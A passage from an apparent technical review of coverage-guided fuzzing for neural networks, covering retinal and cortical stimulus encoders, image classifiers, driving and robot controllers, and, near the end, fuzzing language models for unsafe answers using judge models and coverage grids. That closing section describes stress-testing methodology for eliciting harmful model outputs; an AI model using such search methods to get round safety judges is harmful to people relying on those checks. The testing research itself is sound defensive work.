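In a run of 50,000 tests with ten mutations per seed, the fuzzer chooses a seed only 5,000 times. If K = 10 and most of the possible seeds are added, each is chosen about once. At K = 100, the fuzzer could keep nine out of ten mutated images as seeds, and most of them would never be chosen. These seed counts are upper limits, since one image usually fills several bins at once, but they are a quick way to rule out values of K that are far too large for the time available.

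A sensible way to choose K is to run a few thousand tests at each of several even values, such as 2, 10, 20 and 50, and record the share of images kept and the number of distinct kinds of violation. It's best to use starting images that the main run won't use, because otherwise K may suit only those images.

If a small K keeps too few seeds and a larger K keeps too many trivial variations, the tester can borrow the second setting from co-domain coverage and allow up to five images in each bin. This gives the search more seeds without narrowing the bins. It would be especially useful for total current, which has few bins.

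### Reading the percentage

Both metrics count filled bins on a fixed list, as co-domain coverage and k-multisection neuron coverage do. They therefore meet the three requirements Kim and colleagues set: the score never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on the order of the tests and has a known maximum.

The list stays fixed only if the ranges do. Suppose the tests have filled all ten bins between 0 and 1,000 µA, and the tester then extends the range to 2,000 µA because a larger pulse has appeared. The old values now fill only five of the ten wider bins, so that output's coverage drops to about half. Testers should set the ranges before the main run, leave them unchanged, and put any values beyond them in the extra bins.

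A search may be unable to reach a known maximum. On the cortical encoder, every pulse takes up the same share of its period, so if the tester includes the period limit anyway, nine of every ten bins for it will always be empty. For other bins, it is unclear whether any input can fill them. Downing and colleagues found no image that switched on more than 100 retinal electrodes, but one may still exist. Kim and colleagues point out that full coverage is impractical even for ordinary code, where some goals are impossible and others aren't worth the effort.

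With VO-KMVP, 100% coverage would also be a bad result for the network. When the bins run from 0 to 2, half of them represent violations, so a safe encoder can't score above 50%. If a developer retrains an encoder to make it safer and repeats the same search, coverage may well go down. The overall percentage is therefore a poor target and a misleading way to compare two encoders. It also can't be compared across values of K, since the first image alone scores 50% at K = 2 and 1% at K = 100.

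Reporting each limit separately and splitting the bins at 1 is more informative. For retinal charge, with 1,125 bins on each side of the limit, a report might show 1,060 filled below it and 140 above. The first figure measures how thoroughly the search covered the safe range, and the second measures how widely the violations are spread across electrodes and levels of severity. Separate figures also show the coverage of total current, whose ten bins would barely affect a combined score over 4,520. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend reporting neuron metrics with one score per layer, but they acknowledge that one set of tests may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, with neither better overall.

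## What the direct comparisons found

A tester deciding whether to use output coverage needs to know how it compares, on the same network, with neuron coverage and with a search that uses no coverage metric. Downing and colleagues ran this comparison on stimulus encoders, and Gupta and colleagues compared output and neuron metrics on image classifiers. Output coverage did best in both studies. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how they scored the searches, because the number of failures alone is a poor measure.

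### Counting distinct failures

A raw count of failures mostly counts near-copies of the same failures. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured this effect in ordinary software by fuzzing a small utility called cxxfilt. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's coverage records marked as distinct, then applied every later repair to the program and found that nine repairs fixed all of the crashes. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found many more of these "unique" crashes than AFL, but in any given run it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

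Faults are harder to count in a neural network because it has no faulty line of code to repair. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimated the number of faults by grouping similar errors and treating each group as one fault. They ran each misclassified image through VGG16, a widely used image classifier, and used the activations of a late layer as features of the image. They added the correct and predicted labels to these features, then grouped the errors with a clustering algorithm. Across six combinations of network and dataset, they found between 85 and 187 groups.

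To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on the original training data plus 85% of the misclassified images in one group. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups, so errors in the same group seem to share a cause, though the groups overlap somewhat.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then looked for a score that predicts how many of these faults a set of images will expose. The best they found was geometric diversity, which measures how much the images' features differ. If V is a table with one row of features for each image, then:

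geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

This determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows of V. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box is a square with an area of 1, and the score is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the box is a sliver with an area of 0.1, and the score drops to 0.01. A single exact duplicate brings the score of a whole set to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The set also can't contain more images than there are features.

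For each network and dataset, the experiment used 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. In all 30 combinations of network, dataset and size, sets with higher geometric diversity exposed significantly more faults. Coverage metrics had a significant positive correlation with faults much less often: k-multisection coverage in 5 of the 30 cases, top-k coverage in 4, and threshold, boundary and strong-activation coverage in 2 each. One version of surprise coverage had such a correlation in 3 cases and the other in none.

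These results support geometric diversity, but not as strongly as 30 out of 30 suggests. Most of its correlations were around 0.3, only slightly above the roughly 0.25 needed for significance with 60 sets. The score and the fault groups also both come from VGG16 features, so images that are spread out in those features will tend to fall into more groups, whatever the tested network does. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem on two of the six combinations and found no sign of it, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Their images were also ordinary photographs and digits with wrong labels, not mutated images that led to unsafe pulses. For a fuzzer, geometric diversity is a reasonable measure of how different the failing images look, but weaker evidence of how many separate problems the fuzzer has found.

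### The spread of violations across electrodes

Two very different photographs can overload the same electrode in the same way, so Downing and colleagues added a second measure, violation-space diversity, based on the encoder's outputs. For every violation, they record three numbers per electrode: the proportion by which the pulse exceeds its period, the proportion by which the charge exceeds its limit, and the amplitude. The first two are zero when the electrode is within its limits, and a charge of 1.075 times the limit gives 0.075. For the retinal encoder, this makes 675 numbers per violation. They calculate the standard deviation of each number across the violations and combine the results into a single score. Total current and the number of active electrodes affect this score only through the amplitudes.

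The printed formula mistakenly adds up each value's difference from the mean without squaring it. These differences always add up to zero, so every set of violations would score zero. The formula comes from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who made the same mistake. Both groups' code presumably calculates an ordinary standard deviation.

Even when calculated correctly, a standard deviation can be higher for a less varied set, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out. Suppose an electrode's amplitudes in four violations are 0, 0, 100 and 100 µA. Their standard deviation is 50 µA. For amplitudes of 0, 33, 67 and 100 µA, it is only about 37 µA, although all four are different. A search that keeps finding the same two extreme faults can therefore score higher than one that finds a range of faults.

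The number of violations affects both diversity scores, so Downing and colleagues calculated each score on five random samples of 200 violations from each search and averaged the results. This measures how varied a typical sample is, but not how many kinds of violation the search found. Suppose one search finds 300 very different violations, and another finds the same 300 plus 29,700 near-copies of one of them. A sample of 200 from the second search will contain only about two of the 300, so the second search will score far lower, although its developer has learned just as much.

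*FuzzInsight* measures the share of starting images that led to at least one failure, which is simpler and doesn't have this problem. The share was 65% on average with DeepHunter's rule for selecting seeds and 7% with TensorFuzz's. A new rule that spreads mutations more evenly over the starting images raised it to 78%. A tester can calculate this share for any fuzzer that records where each failure came from.

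### Time, repetition and luck

A fair comparison gives every search the same budget, measured in either tests or time. Downing and colleagues used time, so they measured how long one test took with each metric and gave slower metrics proportionally fewer tests. If a plain test takes 10 milliseconds and a neuron metric adds another 10, the search with the neuron metric gets half as many tests. This suits a tester with a deadline, but the result then depends partly on how efficient each metric's code is.

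Coverage metrics can differ greatly in running time. In the *FuzzInsight* experiments, fuzzing four image datasets took an average of about 128 minutes with the fastest metric, which relies mainly on the average activations of each class in one layer. It took almost nine times as long with threshold coverage and more than two days with k-multisection coverage. Yet retraining on the errors found with any of the seven metrics tested made the networks more robust by broadly similar amounts. The experiments combined the metrics with three rules for selecting seeds but had no run without a coverage metric, so the similar results could mean that all seven metrics work well or that the choice of images to keep hardly matters.

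Fuzzing results also depend heavily on luck. In one comparison by Klees and colleagues, a single run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while a single run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast, so those two runs alone would have suggested the wrong winner. The starting file mattered just as much. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it began with an empty file, but only 24 with a small real one, from which AFL found 23. With real starting files, AFL was ahead after six hours but behind after 24 hours.

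*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reports that Klees and colleagues recommended running each fuzzer 30 times, for 24 hours each time, and comparing the results with the Mann–Whitney U significance test and the effect size Â₁₂. Â₁₂ is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one fuzzer beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting half. For example, if fuzzer A finds 10, 14 and 15 faults in three runs and fuzzer B finds 9, 12 and 13, A wins seven of the nine possible pairings, so Â₁₂ is 0.78. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

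The significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a lopsided result. With three runs of each fuzzer, the p-value is 0.1 even if every run of one beats every run of the other, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With six runs of each, the same outcome gives 0.002. A few runs can therefore establish a large, consistent advantage but not a small one.

Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. None of the evaluations examined in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* used 30 runs, and only one reported a standardised effect size. *SoK* (2024) makes the same recommendations: repeat every run, count bugs rather than substitutes such as code coverage, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.

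### Fifteen strategies on two encoders

Downing and colleagues write that they compared eleven metrics, but they list fifteen strategies. Eleven is the number that use a coverage metric: five neuron metrics and the six new black-box metrics. The other four are basic strategies that use none:

- **Keep-none** mutates the starting images but never adds the results to the seed set.
- **Keep-all** adds every mutated image.
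- **Random images** feeds the encoder random pixels, with no seeds or mutation.
- **Local search** makes small changes to the seed with the most violations.

The neuron metrics were threshold, k-multisection, boundary, strong-activation and top-k coverage. Downing and colleagues ran each strategy from six seed sets and averaged the results over these sets and three simulated users, because perception differs between patients.

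They scored each strategy by rescaling its number of violations to run from 0 for the lowest strategy to 1 for the highest. They rescaled a combined diversity score in the same way and took the average of the two. VO-KMVP, which bins the violation proportions, and VO-KMOC, which bins the raw outputs, were the top two on both encoders. The ranking stayed the same when they lowered each safety limit by 10%. They published these scores for the leading strategies:

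| Encoder | Limit lowered by 10% | VO-KMVP | VO-KMOC | Best basic strategy | Best neuron metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | Charge | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.49 (random images) | 0.32 |
| Retinal | Total current | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.50 (random images) | 0.32 |
| Retinal | Active electrodes | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.50 (random images) | 0.32 |
| Cortical | Charge | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 (keep-all) | 0.41 |
| Cortical | Total current | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.93 (keep-all) | 0.40 |
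| Cortical | Active electrodes | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 (keep-all) | 0.40 |

The best neuron metric was threshold coverage in every row. A score can exceed 1 because Downing and colleagues kept the scale from the original limits, and lower limits produce more violations. (The published caption for the cortical scores labels them as retinal, but the text introduces them as cortical.)

On the retinal encoder, VO-KMVP scored clearly highest, at about twice the score of random images. Keep-all did no better than random images. VO-KMVP-V came third with 0.58 to 0.62, perhaps because it gives no guidance before the first violation.

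Surprisingly, random images were the best basic strategy for this encoder, ahead of mutated photographs. The encoder apparently breaks its limits easily on images very unlike its training data. Some of VO-KMVP's lead may therefore come from steering the search towards such images, which a patient's camera would rarely produce. The scores don't measure realism, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead this explains.

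The cortical results are much closer. VO-KMVP beats keep-all by 0.005 to 0.04, and VO-KMOC beats it by 0.02 to 0.09. A tester of this encoder would have lost very little by keeping every mutated image, and would not have needed to choose bins or use profiling images.

Neuron coverage did badly on both encoders. Even its best version scored well below a strategy that used no metric. This experiment tests the idea that unusual neuron activity might be an early sign of an unsafe output, and the results don't support it.

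### How far to trust the encoder scores

The rescaling hides the size of the differences. If the strategies had found between 9,000 and 10,000 violations, the one with 9,000 would score 0 for its count and the one with 10,000 would score 1. VO-KMVP's 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that it found twice as many violations as a strategy with 0.49, or that its violations were twice as varied. A tester who wants to know how much a metric helps needs the raw counts from the paper's data repository.

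Averaging the number of violations with their diversity is also flawed, because a huge number of copies can make up for a lack of variety. On the cortical encoder, local search scored very high for number and negative for diversity, but its average was 0.93, about the same as the best coverage metrics. Downing and colleagues left local search off their charts as an outlier. On the retinal encoder, it averaged 0.41, below random images. The other strategies were less extreme, so this flaw may not have changed their order, but separate scores for number and diversity would be safer.

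Tuning may have favoured the new metrics. Downing and colleagues chose the number of bins for these metrics based on the violations found in pilot runs, but took the settings for the neuron metrics from earlier papers, most of which tested image classifiers. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that one such setting, the threshold, can matter a great deal. A threshold that suits a classifier may be so easy or so hard to reach on a stimulus encoder that almost no mutated image raises coverage, and the search then behaves like keep-none. Neuron coverage may also have done poorly partly because it was slower to calculate, so fewer tests could be run.

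Violation-space diversity also favors VO-KMOC on the cortical encoder, because every number in it depends on the same 60 amplitudes that VO-KMOC bins. A search that tries to spread out the amplitudes will naturally score well on a measure of their spread. This is acceptable if the tester wants violations on many electrodes, but a high score isn't independent evidence that VO-KMOC finds more faults. Geometric diversity doesn't have this problem, since it is calculated only from the images. The combined scores don't show how much each diversity measure contributed.

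It's also hard to tell how much chance affected the results. Downing and colleagues show standard errors only for the three best strategies on each encoder. These include keep-all on the cortical encoder, but on the retinal encoder all three are new metrics, so the variation for the basic strategies and neuron metrics is unknown. They also report no significance tests or effect sizes. The retinal gap is large enough that six seed sets would probably confirm it, but a cortical gap of 0.01 could easily be chance.

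Finally, the comparison omits an obvious competitor, a search that directly maximizes violations. For each of the retinal encoder's 452 inequalities, such a search could store the highest violation proportion reached so far and keep any mutated image that exceeded it. For example, if total current had reached 0.62 of its limit, the search would add an image at 0.70 to the seed set. Like VO-KMVP, this search needs only the outputs, but it has no bins and does not reward new low values. If it did as well as VO-KMVP, the benefit would come from using the limits, not from coverage.

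Local search is the closest strategy that Downing and colleagues tested, but it picks the seed with the most violations and stays near it. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer also rewards violations, but it gives no partial reward for nearing a limit, so an image at 0.99 of a limit would earn no more than one at 0.2.

The retinal results are good evidence that VO-KMVP can improve a search for unsafe outputs, but the cortical results show that the improvement can be very small. The evidence against neuron coverage is more consistent across the two encoders, though better settings might narrow the gap.

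### Fuzzing compared with ordinary test images

Fuzzing the retinal encoder revealed physically impossible pulses, too long for their period, which none of the 10,000 ordinary test images had produced. The violations that those images did produce had lower violation-space diversity than those found by every fuzzing strategy except local search. This is partly because, without impossible pulses, one of the three numbers for each electrode was always zero. On the cortical encoder, the test images that caused violations had good geometric diversity, but their violations were less spread out across the electrodes than those found with VO-KMVP or VO-KMOC.

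This is a good reason to fuzz the encoder, but it is little help in choosing a strategy. Downing and colleagues don't report whether keep-all or random images also found the impossible pulses. Mutation may not have been necessary. Half of the fuzzing runs started from ImageNet photographs, which were unlike the encoder's training images, and some of those photographs might have caused impossible pulses without any changes. Running 10,000 unmutated ImageNet photographs through the encoder would help separate the effect of unfamiliar scenes from that of mutation.

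### Co-domain coverage on six datasets

Gupta and colleagues compared co-domain coverage, which bins a classifier's predicted label together with its confidence, with ten white-box metrics. They started each search from 1,000 correctly classified images and ran it for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. They repeated every search with five different sets of starting images. These are the average numbers of misclassified images that the searches kept, for seven of the eleven metrics:

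| Metric | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 213 | 62 | 146 | 286 |
| k-multisection | 50 | 190 | 348 | 886 | 2,035 | 3,024 |
| Top-k patterns | 842 | 2,227 | 283 | 856 | 1,930 | 2,947 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 612 | 1,635 | 1,992 | 1,075 | 2,598 | 3,013 |
| Clustering | 459 | 1,494 | 525 | 1,756 | 2,762 | 3,143 |
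| NLC | 477 | 1,230 | 322 | 1,021 | 2,029 | 2,743 |
| Co-domain | 1,487 | 2,384 | 2,425 | 2,496 | 3,704 | 5,206 |

The clustering metric is TensorFuzz's distance-based coverage. MNIST and SVHN contain digits, Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, and the other three datasets contain photographs of objects and animals.

Co-domain coverage found the most on all six datasets, and most of the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, for example, it led clustering by 740, while the standard deviation over the five repeats was 97 for co-domain coverage and 39 for clustering.

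However, these totals, like Yuan and colleagues', leave out any errors among the discarded images, which exaggerates the difference between the metrics. Fuzzing with threshold coverage, here with a strict threshold of 0.75, probably kept very few images. The 62 errors counted for it on CIFAR-10 may be a small fraction of those the fuzzer generated. The gaps between metrics may be smaller with a fuzzer that records every violation.

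Co-domain coverage also rewards low confidence directly, because the cells for high confidence fill up quickly. This is an advantage for finding errors. Gupta and colleagues also report that the images it kept had the highest average uncertainty and the most even spread over predicted classes, but those results follow almost automatically from how the metric works, so they are not separate evidence in its favour.

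The table has no random baseline either, but another experiment in the paper makes a rough estimate possible. Gupta and colleagues used random fuzzing to make sets of up to 10,000 images for testing retrained networks. Before retraining, the networks correctly classified 92.2% of these images on MNIST, 77.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on CIFAR-100. If each set was full, random fuzzing produced about this many errors:

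| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fuzzing (estimate) | 784 | 2,236 | 829 | 1,842 |
| Top-k patterns | 842 | 2,227 | 856 | 1,930 |
| Co-domain | 1,487 | 2,384 | 2,496 | 3,704 |

The first two rows are nearly the same, as expected, because a fuzzer guided by top-k patterns keeps almost every image. The top-k pattern results can stand in for a keep-all baseline on all six datasets. Co-domain coverage found 7% more errors than this baseline on Fashion-MNIST, 1.8 to 2.9 times as many on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 8.6 times as many on SVHN. These comparisons are fair only if the searches tried similar numbers of mutated images per round. Even so, they are more informative than co-domain coverage's 40-fold lead over threshold coverage on CIFAR-10, because threshold coverage did worse than the baseline on every dataset.

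Co-domain coverage has a smaller lead over the clustering metric when the measure is the variety of errors found. Gupta and colleagues counted how many kinds of confusion each search found, such as a ship labelled as a truck. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes allow 90 kinds, co-domain coverage found 83 and clustering found 84, compared with 61 for top-k patterns and 28 for threshold coverage. Co-domain coverage found the most kinds on the other five datasets, including ImageNet, where it found 1,660 and clustering found 1,119.

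The two metrics were also about equally useful for retraining. The CIFAR-10 network classified 93.7% of the randomly fuzzed images correctly after retraining on the images kept by co-domain coverage, and 93.8% after retraining on those kept by clustering. On the other three datasets, the difference was less than one percentage point.

These experiments and the encoder results reasonably support guiding a search by outputs. In both studies, the leading output metrics did at least slightly better than keep-all or a close substitute, while threshold coverage did worse. The improvement varies so much that a tester should run keep-all on the same network before deciding that a metric is worth the effort.

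### A checklist for a better comparison

To isolate the value of output coverage, a study would have to change only the rule that decides which mutated images join the seed set. The mutations, starting images and method of choosing the next seed should be the same for every strategy. Such a study would also need to do the following:

1. **Include baselines that match the seed set's size.** Besides keep-none and keep-all, one baseline should keep images at random at the same rate as the output metric. If VO-KMVP keeps 8% of mutated images, this baseline keeps a random 8%. Any remaining gap must come from which images the metric chooses.
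2. **Include a search that chases violations directly.** Keeping every image that sets a new record for some violation proportion would test whether bins add anything.
3. **Tune all the metrics equally.** Each should get the same number of pilot runs, including the neuron metrics. The pilot runs should use starting images that don't appear in the main comparison.
4. **Report results for equal time and for equal tests.** The first shows which metric to use now. The second shows whether a slow metric would be worth reprogramming.
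5. **Count every violation**, including those on images that the fuzzer discards.
6. **Publish raw counts and keep variety separate.** The number of distinct combinations of limit, electrode and starting image is easier to interpret than a rescaled average. At least one measure of variety should be something that no tested metric rewards, such as the share of starting images that led to a violation.
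7. **Repeat each search about 30 times**, with several random runs from each seed set. This separates the effect of the starting images from luck in the mutations. Every strategy should have an effect size and a measure of variation, not only the winners.
8. **Plot the results over time.** A metric that leads after an hour may fall behind after a day, as AFL did.
9. **Test several kinds of network.** The retinal and cortical encoders gave such different answers that a third network could support either one. It would be especially useful to include networks with only one or two outputs, where output coverage has much less to work with.

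## Controllers and language models

A charge limit applies to a single output, so a tester can check it as soon as the network has run. A steering command, however, is dangerous only if something is in the way, and the collision may come dozens of commands later. A language model can give a harmful answer without breaking any numerical limit. To fuzz controllers and language models, testers need other ways to recognise a violation and to decide which outputs are new.

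### Crashes that take many steps

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, tested how often bad steering commands make a driving network crash. They ran the network 1,000 times in CARLA, a driving simulator, and forced the steering hard left or right in some of the 100 frames of each drive. No drive ended in a collision when one frame was altered, and only 11.5% did when half the frames were. A fuzzer that reported every odd command would therefore mostly report harmless ones. MDPFuzz reports a violation only when a run leads to an accident, such as two aircraft colliding or a walking robot falling.

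The fuzzer also mutates only the starting state. Changing a camera frame halfway through a drive could make a car jump sideways, which no real camera would record. In CARLA, the fuzzer shifts the starting positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the simulator computes the rest of the run. The tester must ensure that a perfect controller could avoid a crash from the new start, because an unavoidable crash wouldn't be the network's fault. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss some faults, since it never changes anything during a run.

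Each test of a controller is a whole simulated run, which can be slow. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz ran about 3,500 tests of one driving network and found 162 crashes. In a simple game where three agents must avoid each other, it ran about 531,000 tests and found 81.

### Coverage of visited states

MDPFuzz measures coverage over the sequence of states that a run passes through, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It estimates how common such a sequence is among earlier runs:

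density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

The first term estimates how common the starting state is, and each fraction estimates how common it is to move from one state to the next. If the density is below 0.01, the fuzzer keeps the starting state as a seed and updates its estimates. In an example by Pang and colleagues, a run with a density of 0.008 counts as new. The update raises its density to 0.048, so the fuzzer would no longer treat similar runs as new.

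The fuzzer also keeps a mutated start if the run earns a lower reward than the run from the original seed. The reward is the score used to train many controllers, with points for progress and penalties for collisions and other mistakes. A falling reward can therefore guide the search towards a crash even if coverage doesn't rise. To test whether coverage helped, Pang and colleagues ran the fuzzer with the reward rule alone and reported that it found far fewer crashes.

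### The same fuzzer without coverage

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, got the opposite result. They first corrected errors in the original code. For example, the seed set in the three-agent game had ended up with the final states of earlier runs instead of starting states. They also had to add the reward-only version for most of the test environments, because the published code didn't include it. With these changes, the reward-only version found more crashes in three of the four environments, but not in CARLA.

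Part of the reason was speed. Outside CARLA, the reward-only version typically needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full fuzzer ran in 12 hours. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used a reward-only version that still calculated coverage but ignored the result, which would have slowed it down.

They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and gave each 5,000 tests, so speed no longer affected the number of tests. They ran both fuzzers on seven environments, five times each, or three times for CARLA. The reward-only version never found fewer crashes than the version with the coverage metric. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and 33% more on CARLA. They also tried three values for the density threshold and 20 combinations of the other settings, and found no configuration that justified the coverage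 metric.

The formula may explain this. For a run of 100 states, it multiplies 99 fractions. The product is about 10⁻³⁰ if each fraction is 0.5 and about 10³⁰ if each is 2. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were close to zero or infinity, which is why changing the threshold made little difference. A metric like this can hardly distinguish a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one.

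The reward-only version keeps the seeds that bring the controller closer to failure, so it isn't a random baseline. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven environments. On the seventh, a simulated moon landing where the controller failed from only about 0.5% of starting states, all three methods did equally well. These results support searching directly for failures, which the encoder comparison did not include. A tester with a usable reward should probably start with reward-guided search and add coverage only if it finds more failures.

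These results give less information about variety, which coverage is meant to improve. Mazouni and Gotlieb compared the kinds of crashes only by plotting them in two dimensions. In CARLA and the three-agent game, crashes from random testing looked more spread out than those from either fuzzer.

### A newer measure of novelty

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replace the density with a prediction error. Their fuzzer, CureFuzz, has two small networks. One keeps its random starting weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on every state the fuzzer visits. The predictions are worse for unfamiliar states, so CureFuzz treats a run with a large error as new.

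CureFuzz found more crashes than MDPFuzz in all five experiments, including 295 versus 120 on a driving network and 658 versus 126 on a walking robot. But MDPFuzz is a weak baseline if removing its coverage guidance improves it. CureFuzz also chooses seeds differently, so we can't tell from these totals how much its new measure contributed.

The experiments also show how much the count of distinct crashes depends on the number of bins. He and colleagues divided the range of each number that describes a state into 5, 10 or 100 bins and counted each occupied cell as one kind of crash. On the driving network, CureFuzz found 10 kinds of crash and MDPFuzz found 9 with 5 bins, but with 100 bins they found 89 and 30. In the three-agent game, CureFuzz found about 85 crashes, and practically all of them counted as different with either 10 or 100 bins.

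Covering more states didn't always mean finding more crashes either. In that game, a rival method that generates scenarios with a trained model covered fewer states than CureFuzz but found 185 crashes, over twice as many. Many of those crashes happened near the edge of the playing area.

### Neuron coverage in controllers

Neuron metrics score each input separately, so they don't capture the order of events in a run. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) applied one such metric, threshold coverage, to two networks learning to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 for one network and −0.56 for the other. The first network activated more of its neurons during training (an average of 95%, against 86%) but reached the top in only 42% of its test runs, compared with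 77% for the second.

Trujillo and colleagues studied how coverage and reward changed as the networks learned. They think the two were negatively correlated because trying many actions activates more neurons while earning less reward. A negative correlation could be useful to a tester, who is looking for runs with low rewards, but this result provides little evidence on whether coverage can help find failures in a finished controller.

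Engineers also test controllers by falsification, a search for an input signal that makes the system break a rule about the whole run. Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres from the one ahead. If the closest it gets is 12 metres, the margin is 2 metres. If the closest it gets is 9 metres, the margin is −1 metre and the run breaks the rule. Engineers search for inputs that make the margin smaller. According to *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), standard falsification methods failed on several systems with neural-network controllers.

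FalsifAI adds neuron coverage to this search. It tracks how neurons activate over successive steps, such as whether a neuron stays active for a set time, and prioritizes inputs that raise this coverage. This addresses the problem of order but requires white-box access. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) notes that several earlier methods depend on information from inside the controller or the system it controls. The MDPFuzz replication gives testers reason to compare any such method with the same search guided by the margin alone.

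### When a judge replaces the limit

For text, the tester has no margin to calculate. A person or a second model has to judge whether each answer is safe, and some of those judgments will be wrong. If fuzzing produces 10,000 safe answers and 50 unsafe ones, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate will flag about 200 of the safe answers. If the judge also catches 80% of the unsafe answers, or 40, about five out of six reported violations will be false.

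A tester who knows both rates can correct the total:

unsafe answers ≈ (reports − false-alarm rate × all answers) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (240 − 201) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 50, the right number, although it doesn't show which reports are real. In practice, the tester has to estimate the rates. If a person labels 500 safe answers and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from about 1% to 3%. At 3%, false alarms would account for about 300 reports, more than the 240 the fuzzer produced, so the data would be consistent with no unsafe answers.

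Fuzzing can make this worse. If the fuzzer keeps inputs whose answers the judge flagged, it will mostly mutate false alarms, and the judge may wrongly flag the answers to the mutated inputs for the same reason. The tester should measure the judge's error rates on answers from the fuzzing run by having people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers. Checking only the flagged ones would not reveal the ten missed answers.

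Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. If one answer in 20 is unsafe, asking ten times will produce an unsafe answer only about 40% of the time. Recording how often an input led to an unsafe answer is therefore better than recording a single verdict.

### Coverage for text outputs

Paragraphs have no natural order, so they can't be sorted into ranges the way amplitudes can. One option is to choose a list of topics and sort answers by topic. With 20 topics and five ranges of the judge's score, the tester gets 100 cells, much like the grid of labels and confidences in co-domain coverage. This grid is easy to interpret, but it has no cell for a kind of harm that nobody listed. Answers assigned to the wrong topic will also fill cells that should be empty.

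The other option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network calculates from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The fuzzer can keep an answer whose embedding is far enough from all the earlier ones, as TensorFuzz does with activations. No one has to list the topics, but the distance between two embeddings doesn't show whether the answers differ in safety. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" will probably have similar embeddings, while a harmless answer about cooking and a harmless answer about chess will be far apart. Binning each number separately doesn't solve this, because an embedding can have hundreds of numbers and the search would keep nearly every answer.

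### Neuron coverage in language models

Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, argue that feedback from responses alone misses safety-related information in a model's internal activations. General neuron coverage does not necessarily capture this information. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven neuron metrics on older language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They counted wrong outputs, such as a news article sorted under the wrong heading, so their results are only indirect evidence about unsafe answers.

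In their first experiment, Ren and colleagues began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They then added 5,000 altered copies that the model either all got wrong or all still got right. Both additions raised coverage by nearly the same amount. On models of Llama 2's type, for example, strong-activation coverage rose by 22.6 percentage points with the errors and by 21.8 with the harmless copies. Across all the metrics, the paper reports the extra gain from errors as 0.32% in one passage and 0.28% in another. Several of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester tell wrong outputs from right ones.

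Averaging each neuron's activation over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text may have hidden some differences. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token and stays at zero on 99 others has an average activation of only 0.1.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it was higher for a varied set of texts than for either of two sets made by slightly changing a few of those texts. It could therefore help someone choose a varied test set, even if it can't identify the failures.

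Ren and colleagues also compared searches, each producing 10,000 new texts by mutating 1,000 starting texts. The mutations included substituting synonyms, repeating words and changing tense.

| Guide | Wrong outputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Threshold | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 s |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 s |

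The combined guide found 29% more errors than random mutation, but the baseline seems to have mutated only the original texts. The TensorFuzz experiments may have the same weakness. The combined guide also keeps a text if any of the three metrics rises, so it probably had the largest seed set. It took over two hours on translation and summarisation.

### What carries over from numerical outputs

Controllers keep more of the advantages of numerical limits than language models do. A tester can divide a run's closest approach by the required distance, count ratios below 1 as violations, and sort all the ratios into bins, much as VO-KMVP sorts violation proportions. This coverage measures how close each run came to breaking a rule, whereas MDPFuzz's measures which states the run visited. The replication therefore doesn't rule out this approach, but the encoder results don't show that it would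 work for controllers.

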